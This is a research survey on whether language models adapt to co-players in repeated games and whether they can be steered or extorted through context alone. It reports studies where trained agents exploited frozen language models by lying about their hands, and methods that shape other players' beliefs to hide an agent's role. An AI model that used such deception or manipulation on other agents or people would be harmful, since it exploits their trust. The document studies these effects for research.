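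The learners in hide-and-seek do react to the model, and ToM2 is the most demanding of those in the main comparison. To beat it consistently, a model must work out what ToM2 will predict from the model's past play, then do something else. Results did not improve steadily with model size or reasoning effort. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points a match as seeker and 11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0 and 16.1. As hider, GPT-OSS-20B lost about 1.6, 3.0 and 2.3 points at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

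Gemma 4 seems to be an exception. As hider, it lost about 19 points a match without its thinking mode and 1.8 with it. The two runs used different setups, so they aren't directly comparable, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

All these scores are below zero, the average for random play, which means that ToM2 was exploiting patterns in the models' play. A model can recover most of such a loss by becoming less predictable, without understanding its co-player. Fine-tuning on good moves may have had this effect. As seeker, Qwen2.5-7B went from losing 13.5 points a match to winning 2.3, and its loss as hider shrank from 14.4 points to 1.2. Both results are close to zero. A score well above zero would be better evidence that a model had anticipated the learner.

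Asking the model for conditional forecasts would be a more direct test. In the tit-for-tat game above, an experimenter could ask what the co-player will do in round 6 if the model cooperates in round 5, and what the co-player will do if the model defects. If the model gives the same answer to both questions, its forecasts leave out its own influence on the co-player, even if it predicts the co-player's round 5 move well.

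### Prompts that model the co-player

Several methods aim to improve play by having the model think about its co-player first. In the simplest, which Akata and colleagues studied in 2025, the model predicts its partner's move before choosing its own. Xie and colleagues cite that work as evidence that prediction can improve coordination in repeated games. A correct forecast helps with coordination because the best move depends on what the partner does. It makes no difference in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting scores more whatever the partner does. The model makes a new forecast every round, so the method allows for a partner whose play changes. But it treats the partner's next move as given and has no step for considering how the partner will react afterwards.

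In hide-and-seek, Xie and colleagues used a longer version of this prompt, which had the model write down the co-player's likely strategy and next action, and the best reply, before choosing. Compared with a prompt that asked only for an action, this improved GPT-5.4's score against ToM2 by 9.0 points a match as hider. The gain of 1.7 as seeker could have been chance. GPT-5.4 had its reasoning switched off in both conditions, so simply having room to write may have helped. Against win-stay/lose-shift, Qwen2.5-32B scored 27 points lower as seeker and 32 lower as hider with the longer prompt, although those runs also differed in other ways.

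Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, developed a more elaborate method for repeated negotiations. In their buyer-seller game, the seller's cost is 43, the buyer's budget is 63, and neither knows the other's figure. At each turn, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It reads the record of past negotiations and thinks of five different strategies.
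2. It writes an offer and a message for each.
3. A second language model summarises how the co-player has behaved and plays its part.
4. The agent simulates the rest of the negotiation against this stand-in, once for each offer.
5. It sends the offer that earned the most in simulation.

The co-player was Gemini-2.5-Flash, which also read the full record of past negotiations. The table gives the average gain in reward over plain prompting, with two simpler methods for comparison. One used a language model to judge the candidate offers without simulating what would follow. The other simulated the co-player but did not start from different strategies.

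| Model and role | Judge only | Simulation only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +0.68 | −1.16 | +3.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | +2.06 | +2.78 | +2.80 |
| Qwen3, buyer | +4.06 | +1.60 | +10.04 |
| Qwen3, seller | +18.10 | +11.62 | +18.54 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | −1.82 | −1.78 | +4.80 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | +10.64 | −1.28 | +14.74 |

The full method did best in every row, but some of the margins are much smaller than the variation between runs. For buyers, simulation helped little unless the agent also had different strategies to compare. For Qwen3 as a seller, the judge alone produced almost all of the gain. The improvement therefore came from a wider choice of offers as well as from knowledge of the co-player. Prompting the model to do all the steps in one long answer produced a smaller gain than the full method in each of these six cases.

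Liu and colleagues say that their method treats the co-player as stationary, because the stand-in imitates the co-player's average past behaviour. The agent does anticipate its influence within a negotiation, since the simulated replies depend on its offer, but it does not consider how a concession might change the co-player's stance in later negotiations.

The theory behind the method has the same gap. It is based on smooth fictitious play, a learning rule in which a player makes a slightly randomised best reply to the co-player's average past behaviour. In simple games, this rule guarantees low regret, meaning that over time the player does almost as well as it would have with the best fixed choice against the co-player's actual moves. The guarantee holds even if the co-player changes, but it doesn't account for how the co-player would have responded to different play. A player who always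 defects against tit-for-tat has no regret, since defection was the best reply to each recorded move, yet it averages about 1 point a round when it could have had 3 by cooperating.

Structured opponent modelling (*SOM*; Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps an explicit diagram of how the co-player decides. The diagram starts with arrows from everything the agent can observe to the co-player's action. After each move, a language model suggests what the co-player might have been thinking, and another step turns the suggestion into new points on the diagram. In the dilemma, for example, "the model defected last round" might lead to "it expects another defection" and then to "defect". SOM merges points that mean the same thing, counts how often each one comes up and keeps only the most frequent. To predict the next move, the language model works through the diagram one arrow at a time, using earlier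 inferences about this co-player as examples.

SOM revises the diagram after every move, so it does not treat the co-player as stationary. It may still be slow to detect a change in the co-player's behaviour, because an old explanation with a high count can outrank a newer, better one. The count also rises whenever the language model repeats an explanation, even if that explanation predicted nothing. Cao and colleagues report that SOM outperformed other reasoning prompts in several multi-agent games. Xie and colleagues' results give some reason for caution, because neither more detailed belief reports nor a memory of its own earlier estimates consistently improved GPT-5.4's forecasts.

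### Why studies disagree about adaptation

The most favourable report of rapid adaptation is also the least reliable. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 established strategies, and report that the models matched or outperformed the best of them. In another test, the co-player switched strategy mid-game, and the models adjusted in an average of 3.7 rounds, compared with 5.4 for people.

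The human figure comes from only ten participants, and the paper's introduction contradicts it by describing the models as slower than people. Some of the payoffs also look impossible. With rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates in 66.8% of rounds can average at most 3.66 points, but the paper reports an average of 4.01 for models after a switch. The two figures could be consistent only if they cover different rounds or the payoffs use another scale.

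A larger problem is that Singh and colleagues measured adaptation by counting the rounds a player took to "recover" after the switch, and their curves plot recovery as a return to earlier levels of cooperation. When a cooperative co-player began to defect, the models cooperated less at first and then gradually more. This rise counts as recovery, even though cooperating with a player that keeps defecting is a losing strategy.

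Even with a sound measure, a switch from cooperation to defection is easy to detect. Tit-for-tat responds to it after one round without inferring anything. The prompt also named the game, so a model could have drawn on the large literature about how to play it. ToM2 is a much harder co-player because its behaviour depends on the model's own record and has no fixed pattern to find. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning showed the same contrast. It averaged over 33 points a match against win-stay/lose-shift in both roles, but only about 1 against ToM2, and it lost to GPT-5.4.

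Players can also adapt without their payoffs changing. Liu and colleagues had two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash negotiate 20 times with access to their full history. Rewards in the last five negotiations were mostly similar to those in the first five, which they interpret as a failure to adapt. But a buyer and a seller who reach a deal divide a fixed 20 points, so if both had improved equally, neither one's average would have risen. A co-player with a fixed strategy would have made the test clearer.

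Finally, a model may fail to maximise its payoff because the prompt did not tell it to. Huynh and colleagues' basic prompt never stated the player's goal and described reaching the target as something the group "must" do. In a variant, they told each model that only its own cash mattered. GPT-5.6 Luna then paid 7.7 units when the risk was 10% and 20.1 when it was 90%, compared with about 20 at both levels under the basic prompt. The instructions therefore caused part of Luna's apparent failure to adapt, but the other four models still changed their payments little between the two risk levels.

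## Can a player be steered through its context alone?

In experiments with small recurrent networks, one agent learned to extort another whose weights never changed, so a player can be steered through its context alone. The evidence for language models is weaker. Trained agents have exploited frozen language models, but perhaps only because those models accepted false claims and did not retaliate.

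### How extortion can turn into cooperation

The small-agent experiments build on an idea about weight updates. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) had simple agents play an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Each agent consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Some agents were naive learners, and others were "learning-aware", the paper's term for shapers.

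The learning-aware agent learned to extort the naive one, even when it began by always defecting. When two agents that had learned extortion this way trained against each other, both began to cooperate.

Two copies of the extortioner with probabilities 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0, in the game with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, end up defecting against each other for 1 point a round. Either would get 2.14 by switching to constant cooperation. Each copy can therefore gain by cooperating more, and if both are learning, both will do so. The extortioners that Hilbe and colleagues considered stayed at a surplus of zero because their strategies were fixed.

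This argument doesn't rule out one player giving in first and the other continuing to extort it, as happened to the faster-evolving symbionts in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. That outcome is less likely between two agents with the same learning rule because neither adapts faster than the other.

The agents also need to train with naive learners. Learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other in groups that included naive learners, but stayed in mutual defection in groups without them. Meulemans and colleagues explain that agents in the groups without naive learners never saw a co-player learn between games, so they had no evidence that their own behaviour could change a co-player's.

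The same account explains an oddity in LOLA, which models its co-player as taking one or more naive learning steps. Two LOLA agents cooperate when they model only a few steps, because the modelled co-player still resembles the real one, which is also trying to shape its co-player. When they model many steps, the modelled co-player becomes an ordinary naive learner, so each agent learns to extort naive learners. Both then score badly because each faces another extorter. When Meulemans and colleagues froze an agent trained with 20 modelled steps and paired it with a new naive learner, it extorted that learner.

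Meulemans and colleagues then moved from policies defined by five probabilities to recurrent networks, where they had to correct how a shaper is credited for its influence. Suppose a naive learner averages over 100 parallel games before each update. One cooperative move by the shaper accounts for about a hundredth of the update, but the update changes the learner's play in all 100 of the next games. A shaper that counts only the rewards from its own next game includes all the reward it gave up by cooperating, but only a hundredth of the benefit. Their training rule, COALA-PG, adds up the later rewards from all the parallel games. Agents trained with it extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, while the same network trained with M-FOS's rule ended up defecting.

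### The same mechanism inside one game

In all of these experiments, the naive learner changed its weights between games. Weis and colleagues tested whether adaptation within a single game could replace those updates. They used the same payoffs and 100-round games, with small recurrent networks that read the whole game so far. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against a random memory-one strategy, defined by five probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network received no label for its co-player's type and had to infer it from the moves.

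Weis and colleagues used two training methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard method that treats the co-player as part of the environment. In their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI), a network learns to predict the whole game, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, a PPI agent simulates the next 15 rounds with this network and shifts its choice towards the move that did better. After each batch of games, the network retrains on all the games collected so far, so the improved choices become the agent's default.

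With both methods, the learning networks came to cooperate with each other. They probably didn't learn this directly from the random strategies, because those seldom reward cooperation. With these payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile only if it makes the co-player at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round. Two probabilities drawn at random differ by that much in the right direction only one time in eight. Defecting is therefore the best reply to most random strategies, and the trained networks mostly defected against those that did not resemble tit-for-tat.

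To find out where the cooperation came from, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process one step at a time:

1. They trained a PPI agent only against random strategies. It learned to identify its co-player during the game and to move towards the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by exploiting the way it adapted to whatever its co-player seemed to be doing.
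3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and weight updates then made both more cooperative from one game to the next.

The second step is the clearest evidence of steering through context, since the victim's weights stayed fixed. The two training methods produced different kinds of exploitation. The PPI extorter averaged about 0.9 points a round, slightly less than the 1 point that constant mutual cooperation would have given it. The A2C extorter averaged about 1.25, and with these payoffs its victim can have averaged at most 0.5.

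Weis and colleagues describe the PPI agent's play as a fairly regular form of extortion, but they suspect that the A2C agent found a complicated strategy that works against one particular frozen network. Such a strategy may exploit a quirk in that network rather than its tendency to adapt, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better extortion.

The A2C agents were also less stable in the third step. They moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later returned to defection. The mixed-pool results were more reliable, with both methods reaching cooperation across ten runs.

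Two ablations (tests that remove part of the set-up) support the claim that adaptation matters. In the first, the researchers told each network who its co-player was, giving it the exact probabilities for a random strategy and a separate label for another learner. In the second, they removed the random strategies, so each network met only other learners. Both ended in mutual defection. A network that knows who it is facing can play one fixed way against learners and adapt only to the random strategies, so other learners would have no way to extort it. For PPI, the second ablation also replaced the pretraining games with random moves, so it changed two things. The A2C version changed only the pool of co-players and gave the same result.

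The A2C runs also weigh against another possible explanation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which presents the theory behind PPI, shows that an agent that predicts its own moves may treat its own cooperation as evidence that a similar co-player will cooperate too. Two PPI agents might therefore cooperate without any extortion. But A2C agents also cooperated in the mixed pool, and they do not predict their own moves in this way.

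### Frozen language models

In the closest language-model experiments, Piche and colleagues trained agents to play Trust-and-Split against frozen GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano, both at low reasoning effort. They ran the experiment three times with GPT-OSS-120B but only once with GPT-5 nano, because access to GPT-5 nano was expensive and limited. With both models, the trained agent's reward rose as the frozen model's fell, but the agent took about 150 training steps to start exploiting GPT-5 nano, three times as long as with GPT-OSS-120B.

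Only the trained agent's weights changed, so it must have influenced the frozen model through that model's context. But the context includes the current round's message, and a model that treats every message as true would be easy to exploit even if it had no memory of earlier rounds.

Even without any history, a model could have caught the lies that worked. In one kind of exchange, GPT-OSS-120B holds rock and the trained agent holds scissors. The agent says that scissors beat rock, so it values the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted claims like this, even though the record of past hands and bids gave it more reason to be suspicious as the game went on.

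The trained agent's gains probably didn't come mainly from lying either. The next table shows average points per round, assuming each player holds the winning hand half the time.

| Trained agent | Frozen model | Trained agent's score | Frozen model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares by value | Shares by value | 50 | 50 |
| Always bids ten | Always bids ten | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Always bids ten, tells the truth | Shares by value | 52.5 | 25 |
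| Always bids ten, lies when it has the losing hand | Believes the lie and bids zero | 55 | 0 |

If the frozen model keeps sharing, an honest but greedy agent already gets 52.5 points. Lying adds only 2.5 points, although it lowers the frozen model's score by another 25. The trained agent therefore depends mostly on the frozen model not retaliating. A player that responded by being greedy too would reduce the trained agent's score to 27.5, whatever the agent said about the hands.

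If the frozen model treats the trained agent's messages as true and doesn't retaliate, that could explain the whole result without any steering. Steering would require earlier rounds to change how the model responds to the same message, in a way that benefits the agent. For example, the agent might tell the truth for three rounds so that the model is more likely to act on a lie in the fourth.

### A control for credulity

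Replaying recorded games would separate these explanations. An experimenter would collect the rounds in which the trained agent had the losing hand but claimed to have the winning one. For each round, they would ask the frozen model for its bid many times, keeping the hands and the message the same and changing only what came before. The model should bid 10 if it sees through the lie and close to 0 if it believes it.

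| What the model reads before the false claim | Bid if it is simply credulous | Bid if earlier rounds won its trust |
|---|---|---|
| The real earlier rounds | Low | Low |
| No earlier rounds | Low | High |
| The real rounds in shuffled order | Low | High only if their order mattered |
| The real rounds, attributed to a previous partner | Low | High |

The last row is there because removing the history also shortens the prompt, which can change how a model reasons. *The Memory Curse* (2026) gives an example from Llama-4-Scout in the traveller's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to undercut the other slightly. With two past rounds visible, the model reasoned about punishment in the next round. With 80, it described a settled pattern of cooperation and mentioned tit-for-tat. Attributing the same rounds to someone else keeps the length and content almost unchanged but makes them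 irrelevant to whether this partner is honest. If the bid stays low, the model may be copying its own earlier bids rather than trusting its partner.

The players take turns speaking first, so an experimenter who shuffles the rounds should swap only those with the same first speaker. The experimenter should also leave out messages that refer to an earlier round.

The same test on honest messages would show whether the model fails to retaliate. Suppose the trained agent really has the winning hand but has bid greedily in every earlier round. A reciprocal player would bid 10 after reading that record and 0 without it. If the frozen model bids 0 both times, the history isn't affecting its bid.

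An easier check is to compare the trained agent's gains in the first round of each game with its gains in later rounds. The first round has no history, so if the agent gained as much there as later, steering could not have added much. This comparison is less reliable than a replay, because the trained agent may behave differently in the first round.

A more demanding test is to train new agents against a copy of the frozen model that forgets everything after each round. If they earned as much as the original agents, the model's ability to adapt would have contributed nothing to its exploitation. If they earned less, the original agents must have benefited from the model's memory of earlier rounds. If they earned more, that memory must have made the model harder to exploit.

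Piche and colleagues have not published such a test. The kind of lie that worked suggests that the deception more likely relied on credulity than on steering, but the exploitation might still include some steering.

### What a player can do to a no-regret learner

Game theory shows more precisely how an opponent can exploit a player that relies on a record of play. The results concern no-regret learners, whose average shortfall per round against the best fixed move (their regret) shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. Such a learner can be a fixed program that only keeps running totals, so an opponent can influence it without changing its parameters.

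In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much a player can earn against a no-regret learner. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player could earn by announcing a fixed mix of moves and letting the other player choose its best reply. In the game of Chicken that Garcia Segura and colleagues used, the Stackelberg value is 3, which a player earns by announcing that it will always go straight, since the other player's best reply is to swerve.

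Deng and colleagues prove that a player can get almost the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's moves is weakly dominated (never better than some alternative, whatever the co-player does). In Chicken, the player could do this by going straight every round. The learner would crash a few times, see that swerving had done better, and swerve from then on.

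The prisoner's dilemma does not meet that condition, because defecting always earns one point more than cooperating within a round. Each time a player cooperates, it adds a point of regret, so a no-regret learner must stop cooperating almost entirely. It therefore can't be extorted or led into mutual cooperation. Extortion works only on players that take the co-player's future responses into account, as Weis and colleagues' agents did.

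In some games, the Stackelberg value is also the most a player can get out of a no-regret learner. Deng and colleagues show that this is true of constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and of games in which the learner has only two moves. With three moves, it may fail if the learner is mean-based, which means that it nearly always picks the move with the best total so far. Here is a game in which it fails, with the steering player's payoff first:

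| | Learner plays A | Learner plays B | Learner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering player plays Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Steering player plays Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The steering player wants to play Down while the learner plays C. But a learner that expects Down will play B, and it prefers C to B only if it expects Up at least half the time. When the steering player plays Up half the time and the learner responds with C, the steering player averages 0, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

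Now suppose the steering player plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. After the first half, the learner's totals are 50 for A, −500 for B and 0 for C, so it has been playing A. After the switch to Down, A loses a point each round and falls below C after 50 rounds. B gains a point each round but starts so far behind that it doesn't catch up until the end. The learner therefore plays C for the last 450 rounds, and the steering player earns 2 points in each of them, an average of 0.9 points a round over the whole game.

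The learner finishes with 0 points and no regret, because always playing B or always playing C would also have earned 0. But it could have earned a point in each of the 450 rounds when it played C by playing B instead. This missed gain is called swap regret, and Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't earn more than the Stackelberg value against a learner without it.

Someone facing an unfamiliar learner would first have to find the right strategy. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which finding the Stackelberg strategy against some mean-based learners takes a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of moves, but only polynomially if the learner has no swap regret. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) also studies how to steer a learner while still searching for the right strategy. A second learner can prevent the steering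 player from getting its Stackelberg value, as happens in a game constructed in *Playing against no-regret players* (2022).

### Do language models behave like these learners?

Language models sometimes behave like no-regret learners, whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the regret of several pretrained models, which were shown after each decision how every option would have done. The models met this standard in many of these decision problems and in repeated games, but GPT-4 failed in some simple cases. Park and colleagues explicitly leave open whether language models are no-regret learners in general.

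To explain the good results, they connect pretrained models to an algorithm called follow-the-perturbed-leader, under certain assumptions about the people whose decisions appear in the training data. The algorithm adds some noise to each move's past total payoff and picks the move with the highest result. Deng and colleagues list it as mean-based, so a language model that behaved this way would be vulnerable to the switch from Up to Down.

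Training a model for low regret wouldn't necessarily protect it from steering. Park and colleagues propose a training objective for low regret and show that, in a very simple attention model, it can produce follow-the-regularised-leader. One standard version of that algorithm, Multiplicative Weights, is also mean-based. A developer worried about steering would need to train for low swap regret as well.

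Other results look less like no-regret learning. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025), a language model played a repeated dilemma against an opponent that defected at random with a set probability. Cooperating with such an opponent brings no later benefit, so a no-regret learner would end up defecting whatever that probability was. The model instead defected more often when the opponent defected more often. Against an opponent that always cooperated, its games fell into two groups, with the model defecting about 20% of the time in one and about 80% in the other.

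The hide-and-seek games of Xie and colleagues allow another check. In matching pennies, at least one of the two moves would have earned zero or more if played throughout, so a player's regret is at least as large as its loss. Over 50 rounds, Multiplicative Weights can keep its expected regret below about 8.3 points. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost well over that to the ToM2 learner in both roles, so its regret exceeded the limit a simple algorithm can guarantee. Gemma 4 with its thinking mode stayed within the limit as hider. One match length isn't enough to show how regret grows, but the difference suggests that the answer varies between language models.

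### Shaping what a co-player believes

A player can also influence a co-player by changing the co-player's beliefs. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) applies this to games with hidden roles, such as Avalon, where players must work out who is on their side. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a player is an enemy, and the player does something an enemy would do 80% of the time and an ally 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the observer's estimate rises to two thirds. The method calculates several such updates in advance and trains the agent to prefer actions that lead other players to beliefs that help it, which may mean hiding its role from enemies while revealing it to allies.

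This method has the same structure as LOLA, with the co-player's beliefs in place of its parameters. A belief over two roles is a single number, so it's much easier to work with than a network's weights. Sane and colleagues report that the method outperformed ordinary PPO and an earlier method that rewarded deception directly, especially when the players' interests were partly shared.

The agents were not language models, and the method assumes that observers update by Bayes' rule. The models that Sobotka and colleagues tested changed their estimates too little as a game went on, so an agent relying on this assumption would overestimate its influence on them late in the game.

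### The missing extortion test

No published experiment appears to directly test whether a language model gives in to an extortion strategy. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021) cites several such experiments with people. *Zero-determinant strategies in iterated multi-strategy games* (2014) describes one in which extortioners did better than each person they played but earned less than generous players did.

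The fixed co-players in language-model studies are usually simpler than extortioners. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* used a constant cooperator, a constant defector, a random player, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also used standard strategies from game theory, in games with an announced length of ten rounds, which leaves little time for extortion to work. The 240 strategies in Singh and colleagues' tournament may have included extortioners, but a model's overall standing doesn't show how it responded to them.

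The test would be easy to run. Whatever its own last move, the extortioner with probabilities 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0 is 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate if the co-player has just cooperated than if the co-player has just defected. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, that difference is enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the co-player. The model would have to cooperate first after mutual defection, because this extortioner never does. The game should be long, with no announced end, and the prompt should tell the model to maximise its own points.

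A model that cooperates more as the game goes on may just be cooperative by nature, so the test needs a comparison. A second group of models could face the extortioner's moves replayed from earlier games, which their own choices could not affect. If cooperation rose only against the live extortioner, the models would have responded to its incentives through context alone. If it rose equally in both groups, the extortioner would be benefiting from the increase without having caused it.

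## Do the results from small agents carry over to language models?

The results carry over in part. Language models have steered each other's weight updates in simple games, and fine-tuning has made some of them reciprocate. Weis and colleagues got small networks to cooperate by training them against a mixture of learners and fixed strategies, but this has not yet been shown in language models. They suggest that the same method should work for foundation models (large pretrained models), which already learn in context and have trained on varied behaviour.

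Whether it would work depends on six conditions. The table's last column covers only ShapeLLM and the experiments of Piche and colleagues, so other researchers may have tried some of what it lists.

| Condition | What the small-agent results needed | What language models have shown | What the two training studies did not try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation within an episode | Networks that moved towards the best reply during a game | Models respond to a co-player's moves but often miss the best reply | Testing whether a model's adaptation makes it open to extortion |
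| Varied co-players | Random fixed strategies in half of all games | Training against earlier versions of the same model did not prevent greedy play | Mixing learners with many fixed strategies |
| Uncertainty about the co-player | No identity labels | Models often cannot tell which kind of learner they face | Comparing named and unnamed co-players |
| Long horizon | Games of 100 rounds, or series with up to 100 co-player updates | Five co-player updates per trial with one-token moves, or ten rounds with messages | Long trials with written reasoning |
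| Pursuit of one's own payoff | Rewards based on the agent's own score | Models learn to pursue their payoffs, but some untrained models help at a loss | Combining this reward with varied co-players |
| Stable training | Tuning for each experiment | Most Qwen runs succeeded, and all three Olmo runs failed | Tuning Advantage Alignment for a second model family |

Neither training study combines the first three conditions. In the small networks, removing either the variety or the uncertainty led to mutual defection.

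### Adaptation without a best reply

In-context learning in a language model may not be the kind of adaptation that the small-agent result depends on. Weis and colleagues' networks learned to adapt because doing so raised their scores against random strategies. A language model is pretrained to predict text, so it may respond to a co-player as people in its training data would, for example by returning a favour when defecting would earn more.

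The difference matters because extortion works by making cooperation the choice that raises the other player's payoff. A model that cooperates out of habit is easy to exploit, but the exploiter puts no pressure on it to change. A model that accepts a lower payoff to punish unfairness would not give in. Mutual extortion can turn into cooperation only if both players adapt during the game to increase their own payoffs.

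Training could teach a language model to do both, but the two studies used too narrow a range of co-players to show this. ShapeLLM trained each shaper with one learner, and Piche and colleagues trained models mainly against themselves. The greedy behavior they found therefore resembles that of small networks that met only other learners. Neither study tested training with a mixed pool of co-players, so their results are weak evidence against it.

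### If the model recognises its co-player

When Weis and colleagues gave their networks identity labels, the networks settled into mutual defection. The labels meant that the networks no longer had to adapt to other learners, so those learners could not extort them into cooperating.

A language model might also stop adapting if it recognises its co-player. It could recognise a copy of itself by its phrasing, or the other agent could give its name in the first message. This is an inference from the small-agent result. Neither Weis and colleagues nor the two language-model studies tested whether models recognise their co-players in these ways, or whether recognition changes what they learn.

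The small agents' label for a fixed strategy was also more than a name, because it described the strategy's play completely. The label for another learner was just a row of zeros. A language model that recognised a company's model would learn much less about how that model plays. But the row of zeros may have been enough to cause the damage, because it distinguished learners from fixed strategies before the first move, and a language model would need to make only that distinction.

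The unlabelled networks could also identify their co-players, but only by playing against them. Partway through training, they opened each game by trying to extort whoever they faced. A greeting that revealed the co-player's identity would remove this early uncertainty.

A separate problem is that a model might recognise the prisoner's dilemma and play tit-for-tat from memory, without inferring anything about its co-player. It would then have less reason to learn to make such inferences, but it would not necessarily defect. Piche and colleagues disguise the game in their prompt, which makes recognition less likely, although a capable model could still recognise the payoffs.

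Recognising a copy might even help, if the model expects the copy to make the same choice it does. Piche and colleagues' ordinary training does not test this, because the two players had the same weights but were named Alice and Bob in the prompts and were not told they were copies.

An experimenter could separate these effects by training three groups of models with the same mixed set of co-players. One group would see the co-players' true names, one would see no names, and one would see names assigned at random. A separate model would reword all messages to hide each player's style. If only the group with true names learned to defect, the cause would be recognition rather than the presence of names in the prompt.

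### The cost of reasoning at every move

Garcia Segura and colleagues kept the compute needed for training low by limiting each move to one token. In each ShapeLLM trial, a player makes 500 decisions (5 parallel games × 5 episodes × 20 rounds). If each of the 300 epochs in the longest runs was one trial, each player generated 150,000 tokens per run.

If each player instead wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before every move, the total would rise to 150 million generated tokens per player per run, or 300 million for the pair. The published experiments include about 100 shaping runs, counting every game, starting policy, prompt and random seed, so repeating them all with reasoning would take about 30 billion tokens. These estimates are proportional to the assumed length of the reasoning. With 50 tokens per move, the total would fall to 7.5 million per player per run.

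Time may be a tighter limit than the number of tokens. The five games can run in parallel, but the rounds within each game cannot, because each move depends on the last one. A run therefore has 30,000 rounds that must run in sequence. Assuming 50 tokens a second, 1,000 tokens take 20 seconds, so generation alone would take about a week even if both players reasoned at the same time.

The mixed-pool recipe would require far more tokens at its original scale. Weis and colleagues collected 20,000 games in each of 30 phases for their predictive method, or 60 million moves at 100 rounds per game. At 1,000 tokens per move, that is 60 billion tokens, 400 times the ShapeLLM estimate. A language model might need many fewer games because it doesn't have to learn to adapt from scratch, but we can't estimate how many fewer from the small-agent experiments.

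Some training with written reasoning is already practical. Piche and colleagues trained an agent against GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, in about 56 hours per run on one high-end graphics card. The games lasted only ten rounds, and GPT-OSS-120B's weights were frozen.

Longer answers also make it harder to learn from a payoff. Piche and colleagues' method gives every token in a turn the same credit. If a player writes 1,000 tokens and then makes a good move, training reinforces the useful reasoning and any irrelevant remarks equally. Training on more games can average out this noise, but it takes more compute. One-token agents therefore take less compute to study, but the results may not apply to agents that reason, because those agents could work out that a shaper is exploiting them.

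### Do cooperative habits last?

Language models start with cooperative habits that small agents lack, but under ordinary reinforcement learning these habits only delayed defection.

Piche and colleagues' training settings did little to preserve the original model's habits. They set the weight of the penalty for drifting from that model to zero in the dilemma and 0.001 in the two bargaining games. Garcia Segura and colleagues' naive learners still ended in mutual defection with a penalty weight that started at 0.2 and adjusted during training. The weights in the two studies are not directly comparable, but the second result suggests that the missing penalty was not the only reason the habits were lost. A much stronger penalty might preserve cooperation, but it could also stop the model from learning to defend itself.

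Agents that learn to reciprocate can later lose the habit. When two of them play each other, both cooperate, so neither has to retaliate, and training doesn't test whether they still would. Their willingness to retaliate could weaken until defecting against them is again more rewarding than cooperating. Regular games against defectors would keep them practiced at retaliating, which is another reason to train with varied co-players.

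Language lets players explain their strategies instead of demonstrating them. In a game without messages, a player may learn that its partner retaliates only after several punishments. With messages, the partner could say "I will share as long as you do" before the first move. This would prevent the early losses, but only if the player believed the message and the partner acted on it.

In Trust-and-Split, messages did not prevent greedy play under ordinary training, and they gave some agents a way to deceive frozen models. With Advantage Alignment, most runs of the same game ended in cooperation. Language helped the players coordinate once training had given them a reason to cooperate.

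### Training that worked for one model

Piche and colleagues' successful Advantage Alignment runs all used Qwen-2.5 models. To test whether the method transferred, they also trained Olmo3 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on Trust-and-Split with the same prompt and settings. All three runs diverged. After roughly 400 training steps, the model's entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens) rose sharply, and its answers became malformed.

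Two of the eight Qwen runs failed on this game. If Olmo had the same one-in-four failure rate, the chance of three failures in a row would be 1 in 64. Eight runs give only a rough estimate of Qwen's failure rate, but the difference between the models is probably real.

The failure shows that settings chosen for one seven-billion-parameter model may not work on another of the same size. Olmo may still be able to learn to reciprocate, since a lower learning rate or a stronger penalty for drifting might have kept the training stable. Piche and colleagues also report no run of ordinary GRPO on Olmo, so the cause could be the Advantage Alignment term or something more general about training this model.

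The models' behaviour also depended on the format in which Piche and colleagues asked for actions. They used one format throughout, citing advice that this is acceptable when building a larger system. A single format is less satisfactory for a general claim about language models, because another format might lead to a different starting policy or failure rate.

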